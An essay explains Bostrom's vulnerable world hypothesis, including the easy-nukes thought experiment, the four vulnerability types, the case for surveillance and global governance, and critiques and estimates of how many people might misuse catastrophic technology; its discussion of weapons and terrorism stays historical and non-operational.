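# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the limits of voluntary coordination

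## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds, roughly, that if people keep inventing things, they will at some point acquire the means to devastate civilization, and that devastation will then almost certainly follow unless states police individuals, and some authority governs states, far more tightly than today. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the hypothesis and first defined it carefully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Much of the later debate concerns voluntary coordination, meaning cooperation that any party may decline or leave and that no higher authority can compel. If treaties, professional norms and individual restraint could contain any invention, the hypothesis would be false or at least harmless.

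Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. "Technology" here includes scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies. European ships and weapons came close to being a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but they don't meet the definition because those peoples had not invented them. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody has made technology policy with black balls in mind. Once a ball is drawn, nobody can put it back.

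The urn is a crude model, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that it makes invention look random. Technologies grow out of related ones, so researchers could in principle map them in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and avoid the dangerous branches. Bostrom concedes part of this later in his paper, where he gives the balls textures that hint at their colour, ties some of them together with elastic bands, and replaces the single hand in the urn with a crowd of scuffling prospectors. The crowd poses a difficulty for Ćirković's proposal, because a map of dangerous branches helps only if everyone drawing from the urn heeds it.

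### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on that idea turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. In a thought experiment, Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery arranged in a particular way.

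Szilard immediately realizes that he must keep the discovery secret and that other physicists will eventually make it too. Few will listen if he asks them to stop publishing without giving a reason, but explaining why would spread the knowledge he wants to suppress. Meanwhile, physics advances until any inventive science student can take a step that once required genius.

In the thought experiment, Szilard goes to Albert Einstein, as he did in fact, and they write to President Roosevelt. Even if Roosevelt manages to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, and the Supreme Court lets the ban stand, the government cannot explain the ban without giving the secret away. University departments close, and the physicists who have lost their field speculate about what the danger might be. Some guess correctly, and one of them tells a colleague to impress him while another publishes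 because he thinks the ban is wrong. Government employees let things slip, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it independently.

Bostrom notes that when many people can each act alone, the chance that at least one will act approaches certainty. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of publishing, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 500 people know the secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that nobody does is less than 1 per cent.

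With secrecy gone, the government can try to remove the bomb's ingredients. Metal is too basic to civilization to give up. The authorities could forbid glassmaking and confiscate windows and batteries, but shards would remain in the landscape for years and some people would hide a supply. The public would probably accept such measures only after nuclear explosions had destroyed a few cities, and extortionists, nihilists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would destroy many more. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, while the authorities rely on informants and raids and execute on the spot anyone caught with banned materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. Even then, the knowledge survives or the next society to study physics rediscovers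 it.

The historical record of how real scientists behaved, which the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), is more mixed than the thought experiment. In early 1939, just after the discovery of nuclear fission, Szilard and a few friends asked laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to withhold their results on chain reactions. Most of those they approached were willing, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused because it doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, feared losing credit and funds to rivals, and believed the news was already out. Its published results prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

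A second attempt worked in 1940. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them, and within weeks American journals had stopped publishing sensitive results. Enrico Fermi had by then reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists misjudged carbon's absorption, turned to the very rare isotope deuterium, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

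Voluntary secrecy can therefore work. But it held among a small community while German armies were overrunning France, and the weapon still required kilograms of material that only a large industrial effort could produce. A delay of a few years mattered a great deal in 1940, but it would matter much less if the complete instructions for a weapon fitted on a postcard.

The difficulty of building a nuclear bomb may be partly an accident. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. It was that expensive because the only known way to build a bomb was difficult, and nothing physicists knew in 1933 guaranteed that it would be difficult.

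### The definition and its terms

Bostrom's formal statement of the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Someone who accepts this can still expect civilization to survive if they think development will stop or the world will leave that condition in time.

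Three features define that condition:

1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns the act.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
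3. *Diverse motivations.* Many actors, both people and states, pursue money, power, status or convenience to a substantial degree. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Students of international relations use the word "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Lechner (2017), in *Anarchy in International Relations*, traces the main theories of it back to Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", the condition of people who live under no common power. In that sense, the citizens of a well-run country do not live in anarchy, but Bostrom's term covers them as well. Murders still happen in every functioning state, even though all of them forbid murder. A society can survive this when a murderer can kill only a few people, but the same rate of failure would be fatal if each murderer could kill a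 city. A world government with ordinary police forces would therefore solve only half of the problem, as would flawless police states with no authority above them.

Bostrom also defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the current population is more than a billion people, and it is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP, by comparison, fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

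Bostrom sets the bar at civilizational devastation, though he also defines a stronger version of the hypothesis that requires human extinction. He uses the lower bar because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and a danger short of extinction could do that. People who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably still want much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. People who value national sovereignty might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. This reasoning seems right as far as it goes. But while the lower bar makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, it also weakens the case for any remedy that might itself do permanent harm, since civilization could recover from some of the disasters that count as devastation.

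Bostrom also describes how a vulnerability opens and closes. In the easy-nukes story, it opens when someone discovers the simple method. It closes when an affordable technology keeps nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when people lose the ability to produce them. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable, but it can be stabilized. A stabilized world still has access to the dangerous technology, but it has moved far enough from the default condition that the vulnerability does not end in catastrophe.

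### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes illustrate what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, terrorism would become a more serious threat, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilization would fall within a few years, because one success anywhere would be enough. With easy nukes, hundreds of people would each destroy a city without coordinating, so civilization could be ruined even if no single person could ruin it alone.

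In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have the ability to devastate civilization and face incentives to use it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, with missile submarines the hardest to destroy. Many strategists believe that this kept crises from turning into war. If submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches almost impossible to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through more or less intact. War could then have started even if neither government wanted it, because each might have feared that the other would strike first out of fear. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter restatement for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, adds the assumption that the weapons are easy to hide, which makes the problem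 harder because neither side could check whether the other had disarmed.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom calls his example "worse global warming". If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might have faced warming of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of the 3 to 4.5 that forecasts typically give, and cheaper fossil fuels would have made the problem worse. No single driver or electricity user could devastate civilization, and hardly any would want to. In both Type-2 cases, unlike Type-1, ordinary motives are enough to cause the disaster, so the danger would remain even if the apocalyptic residual disappeared.

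The last category, Type-0, covers accidents. Some technology carries a hidden risk, and the default result of discovering the technology is devastation that nobody intended. The zero stands for the number of ill-intentioned people required. A possible risk of this kind came up in the Manhattan Project in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly indicated that it would not. But in 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo bomb test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

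In a Type-0 disaster, even well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. For Bostrom, an ignited atmosphere is not quite a model case. If the calculations had shown a 1 per cent risk, the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb, and the rivalry would have been partly to blame, as in Type-2a. His clearer example is a particle-physics experiment that starts converting the Earth into "strange matter". Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), recount that fears of this sort about a collider at Brookhaven in the United States led to a detailed technical report. Physicists' analysis puts the chance at practically nil. The remaining worry is that the analysis contains an error of the kind that Castle Bravo exposed.

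### An older worry, and an open question

Bertrand Russell raised much of this in the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima. According to Hansard (1945), the record of parliamentary debates, he said that atomic bombs would quickly become cheaper and more destructive, and that fusing hydrogen might one day release far more energy than splitting uranium. He then asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must destroy itself. Russell saw no use in "paper prohibitions" on the bomb because he thought nobody could enforce them, and a state seriously considering war would lose more by obeying them than by cheating. He wanted an international body to have sole possession of atomic energy and enough strength to fight a great power.

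The encyclopedia entry on the hypothesis at LessWrong, an online forum, lists the speech as an early expression of the idea but notes that Russell framed it around nuclear war. In Bostrom's terms, Russell was describing a Type-2a vulnerability. The next speaker, Viscount Maugham, thought it impossible to guard against all future inventions and proposed dealing only with the one everybody knew about. Bostrom asks what it would take to achieve the general protection against individuals as well as states that Maugham thought impossible.

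That protection is needed only if the urn holds a black ball. Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", but says the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen points out that the question would be hard to settle, because the hypothesis covers every technology that people might ever develop, and even an invention that wiped out civilization would not prove that the outcome had been close to inevitable. He calls a rough converse the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the world stays as it is. He suspects that many enthusiasts for technology assume this without arguing for it. A long run of white and grey balls is only weak evidence for the friendly view, since the balls still in the urn may be quite unlike those already drawn. Bostrom argues that the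 hypothesis supports stronger surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true.

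## The argument for surveillance and global governance

Bostrom gets from the hypothesis to surveillance and global governance by elimination. He lists the ways in which a civilization could survive a black ball, argues that most of them would work only in special cases, and concludes that general protection depends on the ones that remain. His argument has seven steps:

1. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely for as long as the semi-anarchic default condition lasts.
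2. Four kinds of change could stabilize the world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.
3. Restricting technology and changing motives would give only partial protection.
4. Specific measures such as secrecy, controls on materials, deterrence and greater caution would also give only partial protection.
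5. Preventive policing can stop dangerous individuals and global governance can restrain dangerous states, but neither can do the other's work.
6. A general ability to stabilize the world therefore requires both preventive policing and global governance.
7. To the extent that step 1 is likely to be true, there is a reason to build both.

Step 2 follows from Bostrom's definitions. Step 1 depends on continued development and the three features of the default condition, and each of the four changes removes one of these. Defensive technology is not on the list because it would eliminate a vulnerability, whereas a stabilized world still has one. Someone who thinks the urn holds no black ball could accept steps 2 to 6 but see no reason to act on them.

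### What the partial remedies leave uncovered

A complete halt to technological development would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as laser isotope separation, which could let a state enrich uranium with less energy or in a smaller plant. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones where possible, but this only delays the danger if destruction remains easier than defence. A worldwide ban on any line of research would still require policing and global governance to enforce it.

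How much a change of motives would help depends on the type of vulnerability. It would do little against Type-1, because some technologies might need only one willing user. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be. If it let an average person kill at least a million people, it might about as easily let that person kill a hundred million, or everyone. The number of willing users needed to devastate civilization could therefore span several orders of magnitude, while halving the number who exist lowers that number by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). This removes about a tenth of the risk if the risk is spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, and about a twentieth if it is spread over six.

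The prospects are better against Type-2a, since only a few governments have to change. A safe first strike would be much less alarming if the states involved regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. The prospects are poor again against Type-2b. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent, they would avert disaster only if the saving fell between the two thresholds. He bases this guess partly on how little most people give to global charity, but allows that they might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

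The specific measures fail for different reasons. In the easy-nukes story, secrecy broke down and the ingredients were too common to remove. Attempts at secrecy can also backfire. Scientists' debate over whether to withhold certain results on avian flu may have drawn more attention to those results than ordinary publication would have. Deterrence does not work on people who accept that they will be caught or killed. A careful laboratory achieves little if careless ones soon get the same technology.

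Some of these measures would still be worth having. A new biological weapon might require expert skills and a specialized laboratory for its first few years, and during that time employers could reduce the danger by screening their staff. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to do this. Bostrom points out that a determined person could look for a country with laxer rules, and that the rules focus on microbe samples, while the danger lies increasingly in information.

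### Which remedy answers which type

The two remaining remedies are preventive policing, which applies to individuals, and global governance, which applies to states. Preventive policing would have to stop even people whom no punishment would deter. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that continuously records them. Global governance would have to work even when states have strong reasons to cheat on an agreement or stay out of it.

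| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 (easy nukes) | Essential, because a few successful attempts could be too many | Essential if some states will not police their own people |
| Type-2a (safe first strike) | Little direct help, and it could make conflict between states worse | Essential, because the states themselves are the danger |
| Type-2b (worse global warming) | Ordinary enforcement is often enough; stronger policing matters where harmful acts are hard to observe | Essential where states would leave the costs to others |
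| Type-0 (surprising strangelets) | Little direct help | May slow a rush to use the technology, but cannot ensure that anyone notices the hidden risk |

Better policing at home does not restrain the government that controls the police. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on efficient tax collection, conscription and propaganda, all of which improve with social control. Surveillance could also help to verify an arms treaty, so its net effect on Type-2a vulnerabilities is uncertain. In the scenario of worse global warming, a state that could enforce any environmental law perfectly would still have to persuade other states to pass one. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, so courts could deal with polluters afterwards and the state would not need to intercept each one in advance.

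Some vulnerabilities require both surveillance and global governance. If one person with modest training could release a pathogen that kills billions, every country would have to watch its population closely or find some other way of making misuse practically impossible. A well-run democracy might refuse because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, except that it would impose a far larger risk on everyone else. Unless some authority could overrule it, the danger would remain even if the rest of the world had perfect policing.

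The argument supports narrower powers than the phrase "world government" suggests. The police would need to be able to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns, and global governance would need to solve only those coordination problems that could otherwise end in devastation. Neither has to extend to ordinary crime or trade policy. But the requirement is also harsher than the phrase suggests, because Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could provide global governance by becoming strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, and that the means need not be fully legitimate.

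### What Bostrom claims and what he leaves open

Discussions of the paper often conflate three claims: that general protection requires much stronger policing and global governance, that this is a reason to build them, and that building them would be desirable overall. Bostrom makes the first two. He calls the reason *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in favour but other considerations may outweigh it. He does not make the third claim, and writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments".

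In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study existential risk, Cremer and Kemp (2021) write that Bostrom's paper "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems". They see little evidence that such draconian policies are necessary or would work. Defenders of Bostrom replied that this turns a conditional argument into a recommendation, and that he discusses the dangers of surveillance himself. A similar dispute arose over longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. The philosopher Émile Torres attacked the "turnkey totalitarianism" in Bostrom's paper, a system of mass surveillance that a government builds in advance and keeps in reserve, and implied that longtermists have to support it. Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* instead describes it as a policy that the paper "explored".

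Bostrom's defenders are right about the wording. "The need for" surveillance is accurate if it means a need that arises under certain conditions, but misleading if it means that governments should start building now. The critics have a better point about how readers will take the paper. It appeared in a policy journal, beneath a box of policy implications, one of which is that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom says almost nothing about the two remedies' possible downsides until his closing discussion, because he considers those downsides well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks them minor. A reader who skips the warning could easily think the paper recommends both remedies.

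*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (Brewer, 2022) contains a different confusion. It reconstructs Bostrom's argument with an added premise, that worldwide surveillance is the best way to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, which Bostrom never asserts. Brewer doubts this premise and concludes that such surveillance is not currently a good idea. But a measure can be necessary for complete protection and still be a poor choice if incomplete protection has far fewer drawbacks. Brewer's conclusion is about whether surveillance is desirable overall, so it is compatible with Bostrom's position.

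The step from "necessary" to "a reason in favour" also needs more support. One necessary remedy may do little good without the other. In the pathogen case, for example, one country's surveillance system would do little for the world if other countries refused to build their own. The reason in step 7 is therefore only as strong as the chance that both remedies can be achieved and will work together. Bostrom believes that the combination would stabilize "most vulnerabilities".

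### Whether general protection is the right standard

Steps 3 and 4 rule out a long list of measures because they would not work against every kind of black ball. Someone deciding what to do might care more about how much of the likely danger those measures would remove. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a black ball this century, and that targeted controls on biotechnology and a few other fields would remove four-fifths of that risk. The case for universal surveillance and strong global governance would then depend on how much they reduce the remaining 2 per cent. Nielsen thinks the full remedy is worth considering mainly if the hypothesis is very probably true and a catastrophic technology is close. He suspects there are "other ways out", though he does not say which is most promising.

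Bostrom accepts much of this in practice. He suggests that anyone trying to stabilize the world might start with the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear. In biotechnology, this could mean tracking key equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that fewer people own the machines that make it. But he cautions that such measures cover only some scenarios and may stop working as technology changes. Nobody has a number like the four-fifths in the illustration. In the easy-nukes story, a government that had put all its effort into watching chemists and microbiologists would have missed the threat.

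Many of the targeted measures are small versions of the two general remedies. Monitoring scientists in certain laboratories is preventive policing confined to a few buildings, and a common standard for those laboratories requires a little global governance. The disagreement is about how far such powers need to reach, and insisting on a "general" remedy decides that question too quickly. Bostrom claims only that surveillance could handle a considerable part of the Type-1 range, since some preparations might be too quick or too ordinary-looking to catch. His own remedies therefore also fail a test of full generality. Comparing remedies by how much risk each removes and what drawbacks it has would bring the partial measures set aside in steps 3 and 4 back into consideration.

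### Dangers that would survive both remedies

Type-0 accidents are the clearest gap in the argument. Bostrom defines every type except Type-0 as a danger that arises in the semi-anarchic default condition. Type-0 accidents come from misjudging a risk, so a world government could run the fatal experiment even after a full review. Global governance might still help by stopping others from rushing in while a cautious group checks its calculations, but only if the checks find the mistake. Bostrom adds in a note that the remedies could raise the total risk. Leaders with great powers of surveillance might be more or less prone to foolish decisions, and global coordination might make effective national policing harder.

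In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems that support civilization will become so fragile that a shock sufficient for complete collapse becomes almost certain. This would not require a black ball or anyone willing to use one, because continuing to accumulate white and grey balls would be enough. In the basic mechanism, a system stops whenever any of its *N* independent parts fails. If part *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, the chance that the system stops is 1 − ∏(1 − *Fᵢ*). With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, that is about 63 per cent.

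Three assumptions support the claim that fragility will keep growing. New technologies must go on favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport. Economic growth must not produce such abundance that people can easily afford spare capacity. And weaknesses must remain hard to find, so that some failures come as a surprise. Manheim says that if any of these is false, the hypothesis fails. For fragility to end in collapse, he adds three further conditions:

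1. Technological advances rely on complex systems that people cannot replace with simpler ones, perhaps because the old equipment and skills have gone.
2. Failures are rare enough for these systems to grow far beyond what anyone can maintain or replace before one of them breaks.
3. Failures set off other failures, or many systems depend on the same thing and fail together.

Under the second condition, firms that invest moderately in reliability have fewer breakdowns, but their systems then have longer to grow and become entangled before a serious one. There is also some evidence of hidden dependence. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint had been buying pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut down. Manheim also cites research finding that 12 to 13 per cent of direct suppliers to consumer goods, health care and manufacturing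 firms relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

However, a shortage of metallic paint is far less serious than the end of civilization, and all three conditions have to hold at once. Manheim calls them uncertain and acknowledges that engineers have deliberately made computer networks robust. He responds that engineers protect a system against the failures they expect, often as cheaply as they can, and leave it exposed to others. The argument that systems are becoming more fragile is therefore stronger than the argument that collapse is inevitable.

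The mere possibility of a fragile world changes the ranking of the remedies. Preventive policing would not help, because no one in the scenario is doing anything the police would want to stop, and making people less destructive would not help either. Manheim thinks global governance plausibly would. A failing firm can lose only what it has, but the firms that depend on it also suffer, so each firm spends less on resilience than would be best for society. Regulation could correct this incentive problem, which is that of Type-2b. Manheim also thinks restricting technological development could greatly reduce the danger, whereas Bostrom's argument sets it aside in step 3 as a weak remedy. He wants more research money to go to technologies that make systems resilient, too.

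## How many people would use such a technology

A Type-1 vulnerability ends in disaster only if enough of the people who could use the technology want to use it. Bostrom thinks it "almost follows from the law of large numbers" that enough would, if any randomly selected person has a small chance of wanting to destroy a city. The motive might be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity, and the first attack would give other people the idea. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the group who would want to cause such destruction. One in a million would be about 8,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people.

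Bostrom cites no survey or count for the figure of 8,000. His closest evidence is malicious hacking. Anonymous criminals have disabled city services for ransom, and others have done expensive damage out of political conviction or curiosity. He accepts that far fewer people would set off a nuclear weapon than would hack. The figure is therefore a guess, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. How much such an error matters depends on how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization.

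### The trade-off between ease and destructiveness

The more people each attack kills, the fewer attackers have to succeed to kill 15 per cent of the world's 8 billion people. Reaching that total of 1.2 billion would take 1,200 attacks that each killed a million people, or 12 that each killed 100 million.

This is why Bostrom's team of five semi-skilled people, working for a year, is a survivable threat if it can build a small nuclear bomb but a fatal one if it can make a pathogen that kills billions. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 8,000 members of the residual found each other and formed teams of five. If each of the 1,600 teams built a bomb that killed 100,000 people, 160 million would die. That would be the worst disaster in history, and it might wreck the world economy, but the deaths alone would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. Only one team would need to succeed with the pathogen,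 and even if each had only a 1 in 500 chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 96 per cent.

### Why halving the group helps so little

Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent follows from a simple formula, which also shows where the estimate breaks down. Let *R* be the number of people both willing and able to attack, and *T* the number who must succeed. If *T* is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 1 to 10ᵏ, the chance that *R* people are enough is

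P(*T* ≤ *R*) = log₁₀ *R* / *k*

for any *R* between 1 and 10ᵏ. Halving *R* subtracts log₁₀ 2 / *k*, or about 0.30/*k*. With *k* = 6 that is 5 percentage points, and with *k* = 3 it is 10.

Halving a group of 8,000 attackers lowers the risk from 65 to 60 per cent if *k* = 6. If *k* = 3, it would not lower the risk at all, because 4,000 people are still more than any version of the technology requires. Halving would then lower the risk by 10 points only if the group started with a thousand people or fewer.

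Much larger reductions in the number of attackers would matter more. Each tenfold cut removes 1/*k* of the range, so going from 8,000 attackers to 8 would lower the risk from 65 to 15 per cent when *k* = 6. Moral education seems unlikely to achieve that, but a technology that required rare skills or an expensive laboratory might, since nearly everyone who wanted to use it would be unable to.

The formula also fails when capable attackers are so rare that there may not be any. Suppose one attacker is enough, and that successful attackers appear independently, on average λ of them in a given period. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). If λ is 8, halving it lowers the risk only from almost 100 per cent to 98. If λ is 0.1, halving it nearly halves the risk, from 9.5 per cent to 4.9. Bostrom's pessimism about changing people's motives is therefore justified when thousands of willing people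 could use a technology, but much less so when hardly anybody can.

### Who would want to

*Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares two worlds. In one, almost every citizen has access to many kinds of doomsday weapon. In the other, a quarter of the population has access to a single weapon. Whether the second world is safer, as it first appears, depends on who the people with access are.

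The motive required depends on the weapon. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, an attacker would only need to want to destroy one city, so the potential users would include extortionists and ordinary mass murderers. Far fewer people would want to use a pathogen that kills billions. *Who shapes global risk* describes a test that the philosopher Émile Torres proposed for identifying them, which is whether a person would press a button that instantly killed all humans. Most conventional terrorists would not, since rebels who want to free their country have no reason to kill everyone in it.

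The button test is too strict for Bostrom's purposes because civilization can be devastated while most people survive. Many dangerous people have only one of the four aims distinguished in Torres's later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction.

On 20 March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to bring on the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win seats in the Japanese parliament, the cult pursued chemical, nuclear and biological weapons (the last despite an international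 treaty banning them) and even a device for causing earthquakes. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill everyone except a small band of enlightened revolutionaries, who would repopulate the Earth. Both plans needed survivors, so neither group had any reason to press Torres's button, but both belong in the apocalyptic residual.

Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that could plausibly lead a group to seek destruction on this scale. The first, which they call cathartic utopianism, holds that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it, and Aum is their leading example. The second is extreme environmentalism, whose followers may want to save the rest of nature from human beings. In 1989 a contributor to *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The third, strong negative utilitarianism, holds that reducing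 suffering matters above all. No known violent group has adopted it, but the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that it might oblige a "benevolent world-exploder" to end all human life painlessly.

Kallenborn and Ackerman reason about individuals much as Bostrom does. They argue that among 8 billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that humanity should die. A handful is far fewer than 8,000, but neither number is a measurement. They differ from Bostrom mainly in the weight they put on teamwork. At present, one person would find it much harder to cause harm on this scale than several people acting together, and usually all of them must share the motive. Severe depression or a private delusion might drive one person to it but would rarely persuade four colleagues. If five people chosen at random each had a one-in-a-million chance of being willing, the chance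 that all five were would be 1 in 10³⁰. But cults do not choose their members at random, which is why shared ideologies worry Kallenborn and Ackerman more than the number of disturbed individuals.

Ćirković likewise suspects that even a Type-1 attack would take some minimum number of people working together. He adds that the residual can grow or shrink as conditions change, and he thinks that political repression enlarges it. A rate of one in a million, even if it were accurate today, could therefore change.

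### What small groups have managed so far

The historical record is more reassuring about how many people one person can kill than about how many people would want to kill on that scale. In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, first posted in 2012, the writer Kevin Kelly proposes that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. The weapons experts he asked put the number in the hundreds, whether the method was fire, poison or a machine gun. The worst cases in *Terrorism is not effective* fit that estimate. They include bombings in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang in 2001, which killed 108 people and which officials blamed on one man, and Anders Breivik's murder of 77 people in Norway in 2011.

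Kelly suspects that the pattern holds for teams too. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 100,000 and 400,000, but the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, so the ratio was between one and three deaths per worker. His explanation is that more powerful technologies take more people to build and run, and that the more people a killer has to recruit, the more of them will resist.

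The Manhattan Project comparison is misleading, though, because it counts all the labour of inventing the bomb towards its first two uses. Later bombs needed far fewer workers each, and stealing one would take fewer people still. Bostrom is worried about what happens after someone else has invented the technology.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar doubt in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology industry were warning that guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aircraft, hacking and financial crashes allowed ever smaller groups to do ever more damage. Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also worried about reasoning from extreme cases. For every unlikely catastrophe that more governance would prevent, someone can imagine another that it would cause, and the two are hard to weigh against each other.

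Hanson quotes a tweet by Anders Sandberg, a researcher who looked for a trend in the damage that small actors can do and found no strong one. Sandberg plotted the Theoretical Lethality Index, which the military historian Trevor Dupuy devised to score weapons by the casualties they could inflict in ideal conditions. The index climbs faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But when Sandberg divided it by cost, nuclear weapons scored about the same as the AK-47 rifle, and he noted that the heavier weapons also need large support teams.

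The flat trend in damage by small actors is good evidence against the claim that individuals are steadily becoming more dangerous, but much weaker evidence against a black ball, which would break the trend. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Experience with every earlier explosive supported him. Nielsen also describes an interview in which Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said that one way of making a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. The difficulty of obtaining plutonium protects cities from that bomb. If the flat trend depends on one or two obstacles like this, a single discovery could end it.

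### Biology and artificial intelligence

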